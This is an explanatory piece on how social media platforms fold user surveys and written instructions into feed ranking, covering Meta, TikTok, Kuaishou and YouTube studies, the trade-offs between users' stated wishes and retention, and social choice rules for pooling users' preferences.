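A whole feed can gain more from such a weak model than this suggests, because the operator has thousands of posts to choose from. The top 2 per cent of posts by predicted answer average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean prediction, so a feed made only of those posts would get answers about half a standard deviation better than average. This large improvement assumes that the model works equally well for all posts, but several platforms found that it doesn't. The same model could perform differently on posts about cats and posts about politics, and the platforms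 thought they might have to run extra surveys where it was weak.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a newer model, which predicts whether users will say that a video matches their interests. It is a thin layer on top of the main ranking model and takes that model's engagement predictions as inputs. When it predicts a match, users agree 63.2 per cent of the time, compared with 48.3 per cent for the rule of thumb Meta had used before. It finds 66.1 per cent of the videos that users say match their interests, up from 45.4 per cent.

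Some of what people could tell an operator may be impossible to recover from other data. The film site MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen, and members ignored 98.8 per cent of the 3.0 million prompts. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared 551 of the forecasts with ratings the same members gave at least a day later. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. Members' earlier forecasts about other films, even similar ones, could not replace the forecast about the film itself.

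These 551 are only about 2 per cent of the forecasts members made, since most had no suitable later rating, and on old, heavily rated films the machines did as well as people or better. Still, the result suggests that survey answers are hard to predict from behaviour when they are most valuable, which is when they add something that behaviour doesn't show. A model can at least learn to interpret behaviour differently, for example by treating long comments under political posts as a sign of bad marks, since the two tend to go together.

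### Adding the prediction to the score

TikTok adds its survey predictions to the value function in the same way as likes:

$S = \sum_i w_i \, p(\text{answer}_i) + S_{\text{other}}$

The survey changes the ranking only if its weight $w_i$ is large enough. In the earlier example with X's old weights, the provocation (post A) scored 0.435 and the photograph (post B) 0.345. Suppose a survey model gives A a 40 per cent chance of a "worth your time" answer and B a 65 per cent chance. B then ranks above A once the survey's weight exceeds 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. With a weight of 0.3, A would still rank first, even though the operator could truthfully say that it ranks by what users say.

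Yu and colleagues mainly used their surveys to find what people dislike. Their model predicts whether a user would answer "I don't like it" in one survey, and whether they would complain in a second that a video is sexual, hateful, spammy or otherwise inappropriate. After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75 per cent and dislikes by 2.57 per cent.

Kuaishou uses the answers to train the ranking model instead. Since behavioural records outnumber answers by at least 10,000 to one, the answers would have little effect in ordinary training. Li and colleagues therefore gave the answers a small set of parameters that behavioural data cannot alter, and added a training penalty that pushes the main score towards the order users gave in the survey. The main score is still trained on behaviour too, and it alone ranks the videos. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers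 rose by 0.93 and 0.53 per cent, and watch time by 0.56 and 0.46 per cent. Anyone looking for the survey in a published list of weights, as people did with X's list in August, would not find it in a system like this.

### A question about coming back

*Retentive Relevance* (2026), by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, gives the most detailed public account of a survey in ranking. It compares three questions shown on a large video feed in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. One was "Was this video worth your time?" Another, on interest matching, was "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The new question, called Retentive Relevance, asked how likely the user was to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". Each question had its own sample and five possible answers, and appeared right after a randomly chosen video, whether or not the user had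 skipped it.

The team weighted the answers for non-response and then trained a model to predict whether each person would come back the next day. A user counted as coming back if they watched more recommended videos than the least active 5 per cent of active users. Even without the survey answers, the model had 28 days of the user's history, the same day's activity, the user's reaction to the video, and facts about the video and the user. The table shows its performance with and without each survey answer. "Low-signal" users are those with little engagement history.

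| Information in the model | Answers collected | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, low-signal users | AUC, low-signal users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | – | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Plus "return for more like this" | 63,708 | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Plus "worth your time" | 76,263 | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Plus interest matching | 58,872 | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

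Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Five points of accuracy is a large gain from one answer about one video, and the answer may reflect the user's habits more than the video. Someone who opens the app every morning might tick "very likely" whatever was on the screen. The 28 days of history should account for most of that habit, but low-signal users have little history, and the answer raised AUC most for them. Bakhshi and colleagues checked in interviews with eight people that users understood the question as intended, but that doesn't quite rule out answers based on habit.

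To use the question in ranking, the team trained a simple model to predict the answer for any user and video. It counted "likely" and "very likely" as yes and the two "unlikely" answers as no, and left out neutral answers because they made the model worse. With $\hat{p}$ as the predicted probability of a yes, the new score is

$S_{\text{final}} = S_{\text{base}} + \text{boost} + \text{demotion}$

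$\text{boost} = \alpha \ \text{ if } \hat{p} > 0.76, \text{ otherwise } 0$

$\text{demotion} = -\beta \, (0.38 - \hat{p}) \ \text{ if } \hat{p} < 0.38, \text{ otherwise } 0$

Bakhshi and colleagues do not publish $\alpha$ or $\beta$, so the example below uses invented values, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and invented base scores.

| Video | Base score | $\hat{p}$ | Adjustment | Final score |
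|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.5 × 0.08 = −0.04 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.60 |

The adjustment reverses the order of the three videos, but only because their base scores were close. The boost is at most $\alpha$ and the demotion at most 0.38$\beta$, which is 0.19 here, so a video that leads on the base score by more than the two combined will stay ahead whatever users say. The team set the upper threshold so that 80 per cent of the videos above it would get a yes, and the lower one so that 60 per cent of the videos below it would get a no, which means about four in ten demotions are mistakes. Videos between the thresholds keep their base scores, because the predictions there are too uncertain to act on.

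The team then ran the new ranking against the old one for 14 days.

| Measure | Change (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | 0.004 to 0.056 |
| Communication activity | +0.052 | 0.013 to 0.091 |
| Like rate | +0.169 | 0.069 to 0.269 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 | −0.273 to −0.103 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | −1.47 to −1.25 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 | −1.622 to −1.432 |
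| "Not interested" taps | −2.6 | −3.9 to −1.3 |
| Ratio of reports to likes | −0.825 | −0.900 to −0.750 |

The paper labels these changes both as percentages and as percentage points. Sessions per user is a count, so only a percentage makes sense there. The increase is three sessions per 10,000, and the interval barely excludes zero. The drop in complaints is much larger and more certain, and is better evidence that users noticed an improvement. The table includes only statistically significant changes and doesn't show whether people's survey answers improved.

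### Whose objective the question serves

An operator that judged questions by how well they predict retention would keep the one about returning and drop the other two. Users' answers would then affect the ranking, but the operator would have picked the question because its answers predict the retention it already wanted. Users who answer "very likely" are also predicting their own behavior, which they may not endorse, just as a smoker can truthfully say he is very likely to smoke tomorrow while wishing he wouldn't.

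Answers to the two questions differ most clearly when a video solves a problem. Someone who has just mended a tap with the help of a short, clear video may think it completely worth her time but have no reason to come back for more videos about taps. This may not happen often. For subjects such as learning and DIY, Bakhshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between answers about returning and answers about time well spent, so most people who found those videos worthwhile also expected to return for more. But where the answers differ, a feed that ranks by whether people expect to return will favour videos that leave the problem unsolved.

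"Worth your time" and interest matching may still be useful for retention despite their weak results. Bakhshi and colleagues tested whether an answer helps predict who returns, not whether ranking by it makes people return more often. Meta has tested the effect of ranking by interest matching on Facebook Reels. It added the predicted answer to the value formula, with a modest boost for high scores and a demotion for low ones, and tested the change on more than ten million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ones fell by 6.84 per cent, and Meta reports that retention improved, without saying by how much.

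Other operators have had mixed results. Yu and colleagues found that the share of TikTok users who say they like their videos moves closely with the number of daily active users. At the workshop, several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but others did not, depending on the wording and the definition of retention. So some questions about users' own interests can pass a retention test, but an operator that applies the test will discard any question that fails it, however well the question captures what users want.

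### What happened to Facebook's and YouTube's questions

Facebook had to make such a choice in 2020. It had asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes what came next, based on an internal summary. A team trained a model to predict "bad for the world" answers and demoted the posts it flagged. Users saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," according to the summary. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in the feed, sessions did not fall, and Facebook approved that version. A spokesman said Facebook never changes its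 feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent.

Cunningham and colleagues note that former employees have claimed Facebook picked the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Even this question, then, may not have been a neutral attempt to find out what users value.

Facebook's "worth your time" survey question has lasted longer. Facebook began using predicted answers to rank links in May 2019 and extended this to photos and videos in August, according to Sethuraman and colleagues. In a 15-day test in 2020, adding the prediction to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent. In *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, Gupta (2021) announced further questions, such as whether a post was inspirational, and said that engagement would remain one of many signals. Meta's Transparency Center lists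 "worth your time" surveys among the sources of Facebook's predictions. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for over four years, told Hendrix in 2024 that engagement terms still dominated ranking.

YouTube has gone further in describing satisfaction as its goal. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) introduced "valued watchtime", the time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. YouTube trains a model to predict ratings for everyone and checks it against some real ratings held out of the training. In principle, this is a bigger change than adding a term. Suppose a viewer would watch one video for 20 minutes, with a 30 per cent chance of giving it four or five stars, and another for 8 minutes, with a 90 per cent chance. The first would rank higher on watch time. YouTube does not say that it multiplies time by probability, but if it did, the second would rank higher,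 with 7.2 valued minutes to the first's 6.

YouTube also overrules the surveys. It points out that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but says it doesn't want to recommend them. In its current advice to creators, YouTube gives "long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of the algorithm's two goals. But on its help page *How YouTube recommendations work*, it lists satisfaction surveys as one of eight primary signals and says that the homepage relies mainly on what people have watched.

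### Making the survey the main objective

An operator that wanted to make the survey its main objective would need far better predictions. Meta's formula for Retentive Relevance makes no adjustment to videos with predictions between 0.38 and 0.76, so the base score determines their order. A ranking based mainly on survey answers would have to order those videos too, using predictions that Meta considered too uncertain to act on.

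It would also need many more answers, because it would have to use them to judge its own changes. Suppose 70 per cent of answers are "satisfied" and a team wants to detect a rise to 70.5 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, the team needs about 134,000 answers from users with the change and as many from users without it. At Kuaishou's rate of one answer per 10,000 views, that takes at least 1.3 billion views in each group, whereas a test of watch time gets a measurement from every view.

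More answers would not fix everything, because a change to the feed can also change who answers. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) shows that this biases survey results even in randomised experiments. Suppose 1,000 users all answer a survey, and 700 are content and 300 are annoyed, so satisfaction is 70 per cent. If a worse feed drives away 100 of the annoyed users and changes nobody's mind, satisfaction rises to 700 out of 900, or 78 per cent. An operator that optimised for the survey alone could therefore improve its score by losing dissatisfied users, so it would need to keep tracking retention as a check.

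An operator also has to decide how long to wait before measuring the effects of a ranking change. Bakhshi and colleagues looked one day ahead in their predictions and 14 days ahead in their test, and they say this doesn't establish any longer-run value to users. Facebook's experience suggests that the wait may have to be long. It once removed many of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others and viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active. A survey could mislead in the same way if people enjoy a feed at first and tire of it later. To find out, an operator would have to keep a holdout group for years and continue surveying it, while making decisions about the feed every week.

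Finally, asking about individual videos can't show whether the whole session was worthwhile. A viewer could find each of sixty one-minute videos worth watching and still regret the hour. Some platforms ask about the whole session instead, usually at the start of the next one, and Bakhshi and colleagues suggest that such surveys could eventually serve as the ranking objective. That would be difficult with current ranking systems, because one answer would have to be divided among sixty videos, most of which had little to do with it. A value function that scores each video separately also can't account for the tenth video of a quarrel in an evening being worse than the first. The survey would also miss users who regretted the session enough to delete the app.

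## Letting each user instruct the ranking system

In a survey, the operator chooses which question to ask, about which post, and when. A user who writes "more painting, less reality TV" chooses the topic herself, and can ask for paintings before the feed has shown her any. The operator then has to adjust the feed to match her request, which is awkward because ranking systems usually represent posts as numerical codes rather than words.

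For years, platforms offered users buttons rather than a way to write instructions. The Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's buttons in 2022 and called them "ineffective user controls" in the title of its report. Language models can now interpret written requests, and Meta has built them into Threads, Instagram and Facebook. Instagram's version, "Your Algorithm", began with short videos in December 2025 and reached the main feed and the Explore page in June 2026 (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*).

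### From a sentence to a changed feed

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Your Algorithm. Parts of the system have run in production for more than a year, and it now serves Instagram and Facebook.

The system keeps a list of each user's interests in ordinary words. A language model proposes entries from the user's recent activity, and the system drops any entry supported by fewer than three past events. The user sees the top part of the list and can add, promote or remove entries. The system stores the user's edits separately from its own guesses, and later guesses cannot overwrite them.

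Suppose she adds painting and removes reality TV. She can add painting even if nothing in her past behaviour suggests an interest in it, though the entry has to pass the same content rules as any other. The system then searches for painting videos by keyword, by closeness to a numerical representation of "painting", and with a generative model. If she has watched painting videos before, it also looks for others that attract the same viewers. A small model discards off-topic videos, and the rest join the ordinary candidate pool.

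Most of these newly added posts would rank below other posts, because the ranking model has little evidence that she likes painting. The system therefore temporarily boosts their scores. It also reserves a few of the top positions for posts that match recent requests, so that some appear even when the boost is too small. A separate filter removes reality TV posts after retrieval.

The system also limits how many painting videos she gets. It counts the ones she has recently seen, including those the ordinary recommender found by itself, and gives older views less weight. When the count is high, the system promotes painting videos less, and when it is low, the system may search for more. Meta used to update these counts daily. When it switched to real-time counts and adjusted the limits, its measure of days on which one interest dominates the feed fell by 15.4 per cent in a six-day randomised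 test.

These steps do not change the ranking model's parameters, but her reactions to the painting videos do, because the system records them as ordinary behaviour. Guo and colleagues intend the dedicated searches to supply painting videos until the ordinary recommender has learned to do so, and to start again if the recommender stops.

### How often a request takes effect

On the day they added new interests, Instagram users received at least one matching video for an average of 79.6 per cent of those interests. This figure excludes people who watched ten or fewer videos afterwards. Matching videos made up at least 5 per cent of recommendations for 82.6 per cent of eligible users with a declared interest. A separate AI model that examined the videos themselves classified 87.2 per cent of the matches as on topic.

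To find out which parts of the system mattered, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions with more and more layers switched off. The table lists the additional loss at each step, in order.

| Layer removed | Loss in same-day delivery (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ranking boosts | 8.7 |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 |
| Dedicated searches for candidates | 13.7 |
| All layers | 33.5 |

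They also switched off the suppression filter, which made no measurable difference to the delivery of requested videos. Even with every layer off, many requests still led to a match, because the ordinary recommender sometimes shows painting anyway. Subtracting 33.5 from 79.6 suggests that this happened for about 46 per cent of requests, but the estimate is rough because the experiment used a slightly narrower definition of a match.

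The size of each loss depends on the order in which the layers were removed. For example, the reserved positions were still in place when the boosts were removed, and could partly compensate for them. When Guo and colleagues instead measured whether a match appeared among the first 16 videos, the three layers each accounted for 12 to 13 points. On either measure, a control that only re-ranked the existing pool would have delivered much less of what people asked for.

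Removing a topic seems to be harder. The original filter worked on the labels of topic clusters, so a reality TV clip filed under celebrity news would presumably still reach a user who had asked not to see reality TV. Meta added a second step that demotes ordinary recommendations resembling a suppressed interest, and compared the two steps together with the filter alone. With the second step, the share of suppressed interests that reappeared was 11.8 per cent lower on the same day, 21.8 per cent at 7 days, 15.3 per cent at 14 and 24.0 per cent at 28. Guo and colleagues don't say how many still reappeared. If the share at 28 days was 50 per cent with the filter alone, it would be 38 per cent with the second step.

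### More likes, less viewing time

People reacted to requested videos in two ways. The table compares videos that matched a declared interest with other videos recommended to the same group of users, and with videos that users viewed through Instagram's search.

| Measure | Against other recommendations | Against videos from search |
|---|---|---|
| Like rate | 11.55%, against 9.90% | 1.9 times as high |
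| Positive taps per negative tap on content controls | 6.44, against 2.95 | – |
| Skipped within three seconds | 1.6 points more often | 8.4 points less often |
| Viewing time per video shown | 10% lower | 26% higher |

Lower viewing time doesn't necessarily mean that people regretted their requests. The system chooses ordinary recommendations largely by predicted engagement, while it included some of the requested videos through a boost or a reserved position. Choosing videos in almost any other way would probably reduce viewing time somewhat. About one in eight matches was also off topic, and painting videos may be shorter than the rest.

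Another possibility is that people ask for what they would ideally watch, like the less popular but more worthwhile "ideal" articles in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment. The likes and positive taps fit this explanation, but Guo and colleagues compared videos already in people's feeds, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right.

Whatever the cause, the ranking model learns from the result. Suppose, with invented weights, that it scores a video as

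$S = w \, p(\text{like}) + 0.02 \times \text{expected seconds of viewing}$

Suppose this user watches an ordinary video for 20 seconds and a painting video for 18, with the like rates in the table. If $w = 1$, the ordinary video scores 0.499 and the painting video 0.476, so the painting video ranks lower once its temporary boost ends. If $w = 5$, the scores are 0.895 and 0.938, and the painting video ranks higher. The order switches at a weight of about 2.4.

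Whether her request still has an effect after the boost ends therefore depends partly on how much weight the operator gives a like relative to two seconds of viewing. She has no control over those weights, and Guo and colleagues do not publish Instagram's. If viewing time counts heavily, the ordinary recommender will tend to learn that painting is a poor choice for her, and the dedicated searches will have to keep supplying more of it.

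### What a request leaves in place

The engagement objective also affects which painting videos she gets. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related Meta system that searches the available posts for each new interest and keeps the ones with the highest predicted engagement. A request for painting may therefore bring up quarrels about painting, like the gardeners' quarrels over peat.

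The system then gives each post a score for how well it matches the user's stated preferences, and blends it with predicted engagement:

$S_{\text{final}} = \alpha \, S_{\text{request}} + (1-\alpha) \, S_{\text{engagement}}$

If a celebrity clip has an engagement score of 0.6 and a request score of 0.2, and a painting lesson has scores of 0.3 and 0.9, the lesson ranks higher only if $\alpha$, which Meta sets, is above 0.3. Posts that match something the user dislikes get negative request scores, and the system deletes any post whose request score falls below a threshold, however engaging it is. A request to see less of something can therefore remove a post regardless of engagement, but a request to see more is always weighed against engagement.

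Meta tested the system for several months on adults in the United States and Canada. In this test, users could only tap options that a language model had written for the post in front of them, such as a sub-topic or a style, and could not type requests. Dislikes fell by 2.74 per cent and dismissals by 1.70 per cent, while consumption of new interests rose by 0.16 per cent. Another group, which got the new options without the new ranking, clicked more, but its dislikes and dismissals did not fall significantly, which suggests that the options alone do little to improve the feed.

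Xu and colleagues also checked whether the ordinary ranking model's predictions already reflected these users' stated preferences. The model predicts the chance that a user will tap "show less" on a post. At the 90th percentile, the predicted chance was 0.199 for posts that didn't match the user's stated preferences and 0.208 for posts that did, so the prediction was useless for telling them apart. X's formula uses a similar prediction for its "not interested" term. X's model may do better than Meta's, but giving a predicted tap a large weight doesn't guarantee that the ranking follows users' stated preferences.

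Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, propose a research method that takes requests further. It adds a term to the usual weighted sum:

$S(u,i,r) = S_{\text{base}}(u,i) + w_{\text{control}} \, v(u,i,r)$

Here $v$ estimates how satisfied user $u$ would be with item $i$ given the written request $r$. A language model could estimate this directly, but it would have to judge every item again for each new request, and a large platform has billions of items. Carroll and colleagues had a language model judge films against simulated requests, and used 220,000 of the resulting examples to train smaller models to imitate its judgements. The smaller models represent each film as a list of numbers in advance, so a new request requires running a model once and doing some multiplication, which is little enough computation for retrieval as well as ranking.

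Researchers tested the method on 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films with genre and decade filters, and eight minutes with the same filters plus written requests. On seven-point scales, requests raised the average rating for control from 4.4 to 5.4, for satisfaction with the recommendations from 4.9 to 5.7, and for ease of expressing preferences from 3.2 to 6.2. People marked 16 per cent of films as interesting with requests and 14 per cent without, which is not a significant difference. The participants were film enthusiasts who were deliberately looking for a film, so the results may not apply to people casually scrolling through a feed.

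Users can ask CTRL-Rec for more than topics. Carroll and colleagues' examples include a request for respectful posts from a different perspective, and a platform that honoured it would change part of what its formula rewards. But the formula would still include the engagement terms, and by default the operator would choose $w_{\text{control}}$, probably with the same tests it uses for other weights. Carroll and colleagues note that a platform could easily let users set this weight themselves.

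Instagram's current controls are narrower. They change which topics the system looks for and promotes, but not the engagement weights. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) points out that users still want a chronological feed of the people they follow, which no list of topics will produce.

### How long an instruction lasts

Threads, Meta's text-based network, treats requests as temporary. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes the first version, from February, in which a user changes her feed for three days by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo". Anyone who reposts it gets the same change. A private version followed in June, with a choice of one, three or seven days, according to ChatAI's *Social Platforms Turn to AI-Powered Feed Customization*. Temporary changes suit someone who wants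 more basketball during a final, or no mention of a series she hasn't finished.

Facebook's control, launched in October 2026, lets people add and remove topics or describe what they want to a chatbot. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question after someone taps "interested" or "not interested" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Meta says recommendations can change within the same session.

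TikTok offers a fixed set of topics instead. AIChief, a news site, notes that TikTok's "Creative arts" topic covers painting, drawing, graphic design and art tutorials, so a user can't ask for painting alone. TikTok says its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely.

### When behaviour contradicts the instruction

A user may ask for painting videos and then skip them all, or remove reality TV and then watch a stray clip of it to the end. Platforms have no agreed rule for what the system should conclude when a user's behavior conflicts with their instructions.

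On Threads, a user's behaviour outweighs her request in the long run, because the request expires but the viewing it led to still affects the ranking. Connor Hayes, who runs Threads, told Technology Magazine that engaging with lots of the requested posts "should teach the main algo" to keep showing them (*How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*). On Instagram, the user's list of interests takes precedence over her behaviour until she changes it. Her behaviour still trains the ranking model, though, and older interests qualify for some of the new searches only above a threshold of recent views, so painting could stay on her list while she is shown fewer painting videos.

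*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) argues that a user's deliberate correction should outrank their behaviour. Trattner imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is being tested for it. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed keeps showing material about the illness. Facebook combines instructions with its existing signals, and Trattner objects that users of such a system can't know when an instruction will stop working. He wants an explicit pause or removal to hold for its stated duration unless the user changes it. A milder "show less" could still adapt to the user's behaviour.

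Guo and colleagues' data support him to some extent. They asked 393 people to review the interests the system had inferred, and collected 7,261 ratings. People accepted about 88.5 per cent of the entries, so behaviour was usually a decent guide to their interests. Of the entries they rejected, 41 per cent reflected things they had viewed without being interested, 29 per cent reflected interests that had passed, and 21 per cent were of no personal interest. In most rejections, the system had probably recorded the behaviour correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

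The opposite worry is that instructions go stale. Barua and colleagues found that people often revise their wishes when asked, so a request that lasts until the user remembers to cancel it could easily stay in effect after the user has stopped wanting it.

It might help to treat requests to add a topic differently from requests to remove one. People often remove reality TV because they can't help watching it, so the operator learns almost nothing new when someone who removed it watches another clip. The operator learns more when a user skips videos on a topic she requested. If she asked for painting and has skipped thirty painting videos in a row, she may have changed her mind, or the system may be finding the wrong kind of painting, and the operator could ask her which it is. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest asking users about their preferences when their habits shift.

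Trattner also proposes testing whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date. Meta's 28-day measurements come close to this test, although the users had never agreed to an end date. Some suppressed interests returned.

### How many people use the controls

Most of the platforms at the 2024 workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that at most a few per cent of users actively used ranking controls other than following accounts. According to a 2022 study, between 1 and 10 per cent of Twitter users opted out of the algorithmic feed.

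Written requests may attract more people, because writing a sentence is easier than using a settings menu. Workshop participants saw this potential but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write full sentences. The new Meta papers don't resolve this, because they don't report what share of users took part. Guo and colleagues' figure of 82.6 per cent covers only people who had declared an interest. Xu and colleagues name low participation as a key limitation of their system, since people who rarely use the controls mostly get the ordinary ranking.

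More users give instructions when the controls are easier to see. One platform at the workshop raised participation as much as tenfold this way. *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a similar effort, a prototype that opens Your Algorithm when the user drags down the home screen. But if 1 per cent of users gave instructions at the start, a tenfold increase would still leave 90 per cent giving none.

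Defaults have a much larger effect. An internal Meta document from 2021, made public through a court case, compares two versions of a setting that hides like counts. Only 0.72 per cent of people turned the setting on when it was off by default, while 35 per cent kept it on when it was on by default. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the default determined whether like counts were hidden for about a third of users. The other 65 per cent turned the setting off, so people can use controls when they notice something they dislike. But a ranking objective is harder to notice than a missing like count. An operator that made users' stated preferences the default would reach far more people than one that offered them as an option.

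The few people who use controls can still affect everyone else's feed. In 2022 Facebook used taps on the "X" on posts, along with other lightweight negative feedback, to predict which posts people would dislike, and added the prediction to its ranking. "Worth your time" survey scores rose by 3.3 per cent, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. Most of the people who benefited had probably never tapped the "X", so a small and unrepresentative group had helped decide what they saw.

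## Combining many users' preferences into one target

An operator that uses some people's taps or survey answers to rank posts for everyone needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one score, weight or decision. Social choice theory, the study of such rules, goes back to eighteenth-century arguments about how to run elections.

An operator often doesn't need to combine users' preferences into a single target. If one user wants painting and another wants basketball, each can have a different feed, and nobody has to decide which subject is better. But the operator can't set everything separately for each user. For example, users share a ranking model, so data from some users affects its predictions for others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms* (2025) analyses a shared recommender mathematically. In one of its results, users in the majority get their favourite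 item, while users in the minority get, at best, the popular item they like most.

Users also share default settings and creators, who usually make one post for the whole audience. If nine feeds in ten reward provocations, creators will make provocations, and a user whose own feed ranks provocations low will still have fewer good photographs in the candidate pool. Finally, feeds affect people who don't use them. Someone may enjoy a feed full of false rumours about a neighbour, but the neighbour's interests matter too.

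### Judgements, weights and rules

Users could judge posts, as they do in Community Notes and Tournesol, and the operator could combine their judgements into a score for each post. Users could instead say how much each quality of a post should count, and the operator could combine their answers into the weights of one value function. Or they could vote on rules, such as whether new users start with a chronological feed.

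Pooling users' weights leaves more room for individual differences than pooling their judgements does. If the value function uses personal predictions, such as the chance that a given user will find a post worthwhile, a common set of weights still produces a different feed for each user.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) shows what users' weights might look like. It ranks posts by the values they express, such as humility or achievement, and users can set a slider for each value from −1 to 1. The method ranks each user's feed separately, but an operator could average everyone's sliders to get a default. If $w_{ik}$ is user $i$'s weight on value $k$, and $v_k$ is how strongly a post expresses that value, this gives the same result as scoring the post with each user's own formula and averaging the scores:

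$\sum_k \bar{w}_k v_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \sum_k w_{ik} v_k$

Combining users' slider settings by taking the median of each slider can erase every user's preferences. Suppose there are three sliders, and each of three users sets a different one to 1 and leaves the other two at 0. The median of every slider is 0, so the pooled formula gives every post a score of zero.

### Whose preferences engagement data counts

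An operator that ranks by engagement already has an aggregation rule, which weights users in proportion to their activity. Suppose that 90 of a platform's 100 users see 10 posts a day each and the other 10 see 200 each. Those 10 users account for 2,000 of the day's 2,900 views, or 69 per cent.

Suppose also that the light users like 10 per cent of the provocations they see and the heavy users like 40 per cent, while everyone likes 20 per cent of the photographs. Across all views, provocations have a like rate of 31 per cent, higher than the photographs. If each person counts equally, the rate is 13 per cent, lower than the photographs. A model that takes the viewer's identity as an input can learn each group's rate. But the pooled rate matters wherever the operator uses one number for everyone, for example when it chooses posts for a new user or tests a weight by its effect on total likes.

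Surveys can have the same bias. Kuaishou shows its survey on a fixed share of video views, so in this example the ten heavy users would also get 69 per cent of the questions. TikTok's correction for non-response would not fix this by itself, because it makes the answers representative of the surveys shown, not of the users. To count users equally, an operator has to divide the weight of each user's answers by the number of surveys that user was shown.

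Heavy users arguably should count for more than other users, because they spend more time on the feed and so have more at stake. An operator that wants to maximise satisfaction per view should give them 69 per cent of the weight. But some of them may be heavy users only because the feed hooks them, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Weighting users by their views would then give the most influence to clicks that are poor evidence of what people want.

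### Three rules with three winners

Even when everyone counts once, the result depends on the rule. Suppose five users rate three posts from 0 to 10.

| Post | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocation | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Photograph | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Repair guide | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 | 5 |

The provocation has the highest mean because two users love it. The photograph has the highest median, and would still have it no matter how much users 1 and 2 hated it. The repair guide wins by pairwise majority, which compares the posts two at a time and counts how many users prefer each. Users 3, 4 and 5 prefer it to the provocation, and users 1, 2 and 3 prefer it to the photograph.

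Each of these results is correct under its own rule. The mean reflects how strongly people feel, so anyone with extreme ratings has a lot of influence on it. Pairwise majority ignores strength, and here the guide beats the photograph partly because two users gave the guide a 1 instead of a 0.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose three users vote on whether the default feed should favour informative posts, entertaining posts or news from friends. Their rankings are:

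- User 1: informative, entertaining, friends
- User 2: entertaining, friends, informative
- User 3: friends, informative, entertaining

Of three users, two prefer informative posts to entertaining ones, two prefer entertaining posts to news from friends, and two prefer news from friends to informative posts. Each user has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. If the platform's operator holds two votes in sequence, it can make any of the three types of post win by choosing the order. For news from friends to win, the operator first holds a vote between informative and entertaining posts, which informative posts win, and then a vote between informative posts and news from friends.

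Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters in which three respectable rules give three different rankings. Here it is with the same three objectives:

| Users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Informative | Entertaining | Friends |
| 4 | Informative | Friends | Entertaining |
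| 9 | Entertaining | Friends | Informative |
| 4 | Friends | Informative | Entertaining |
| 2 | Friends | Entertaining | Informative |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. "Friends" wins with 25 points, ahead of "entertaining" with 24 and "informative" with 20. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is "friends", and "informative" then beats "entertaining" by 12 to 11. The majorities form the same cycle as before. A rule called ranked pairs breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, which puts "entertaining" first.

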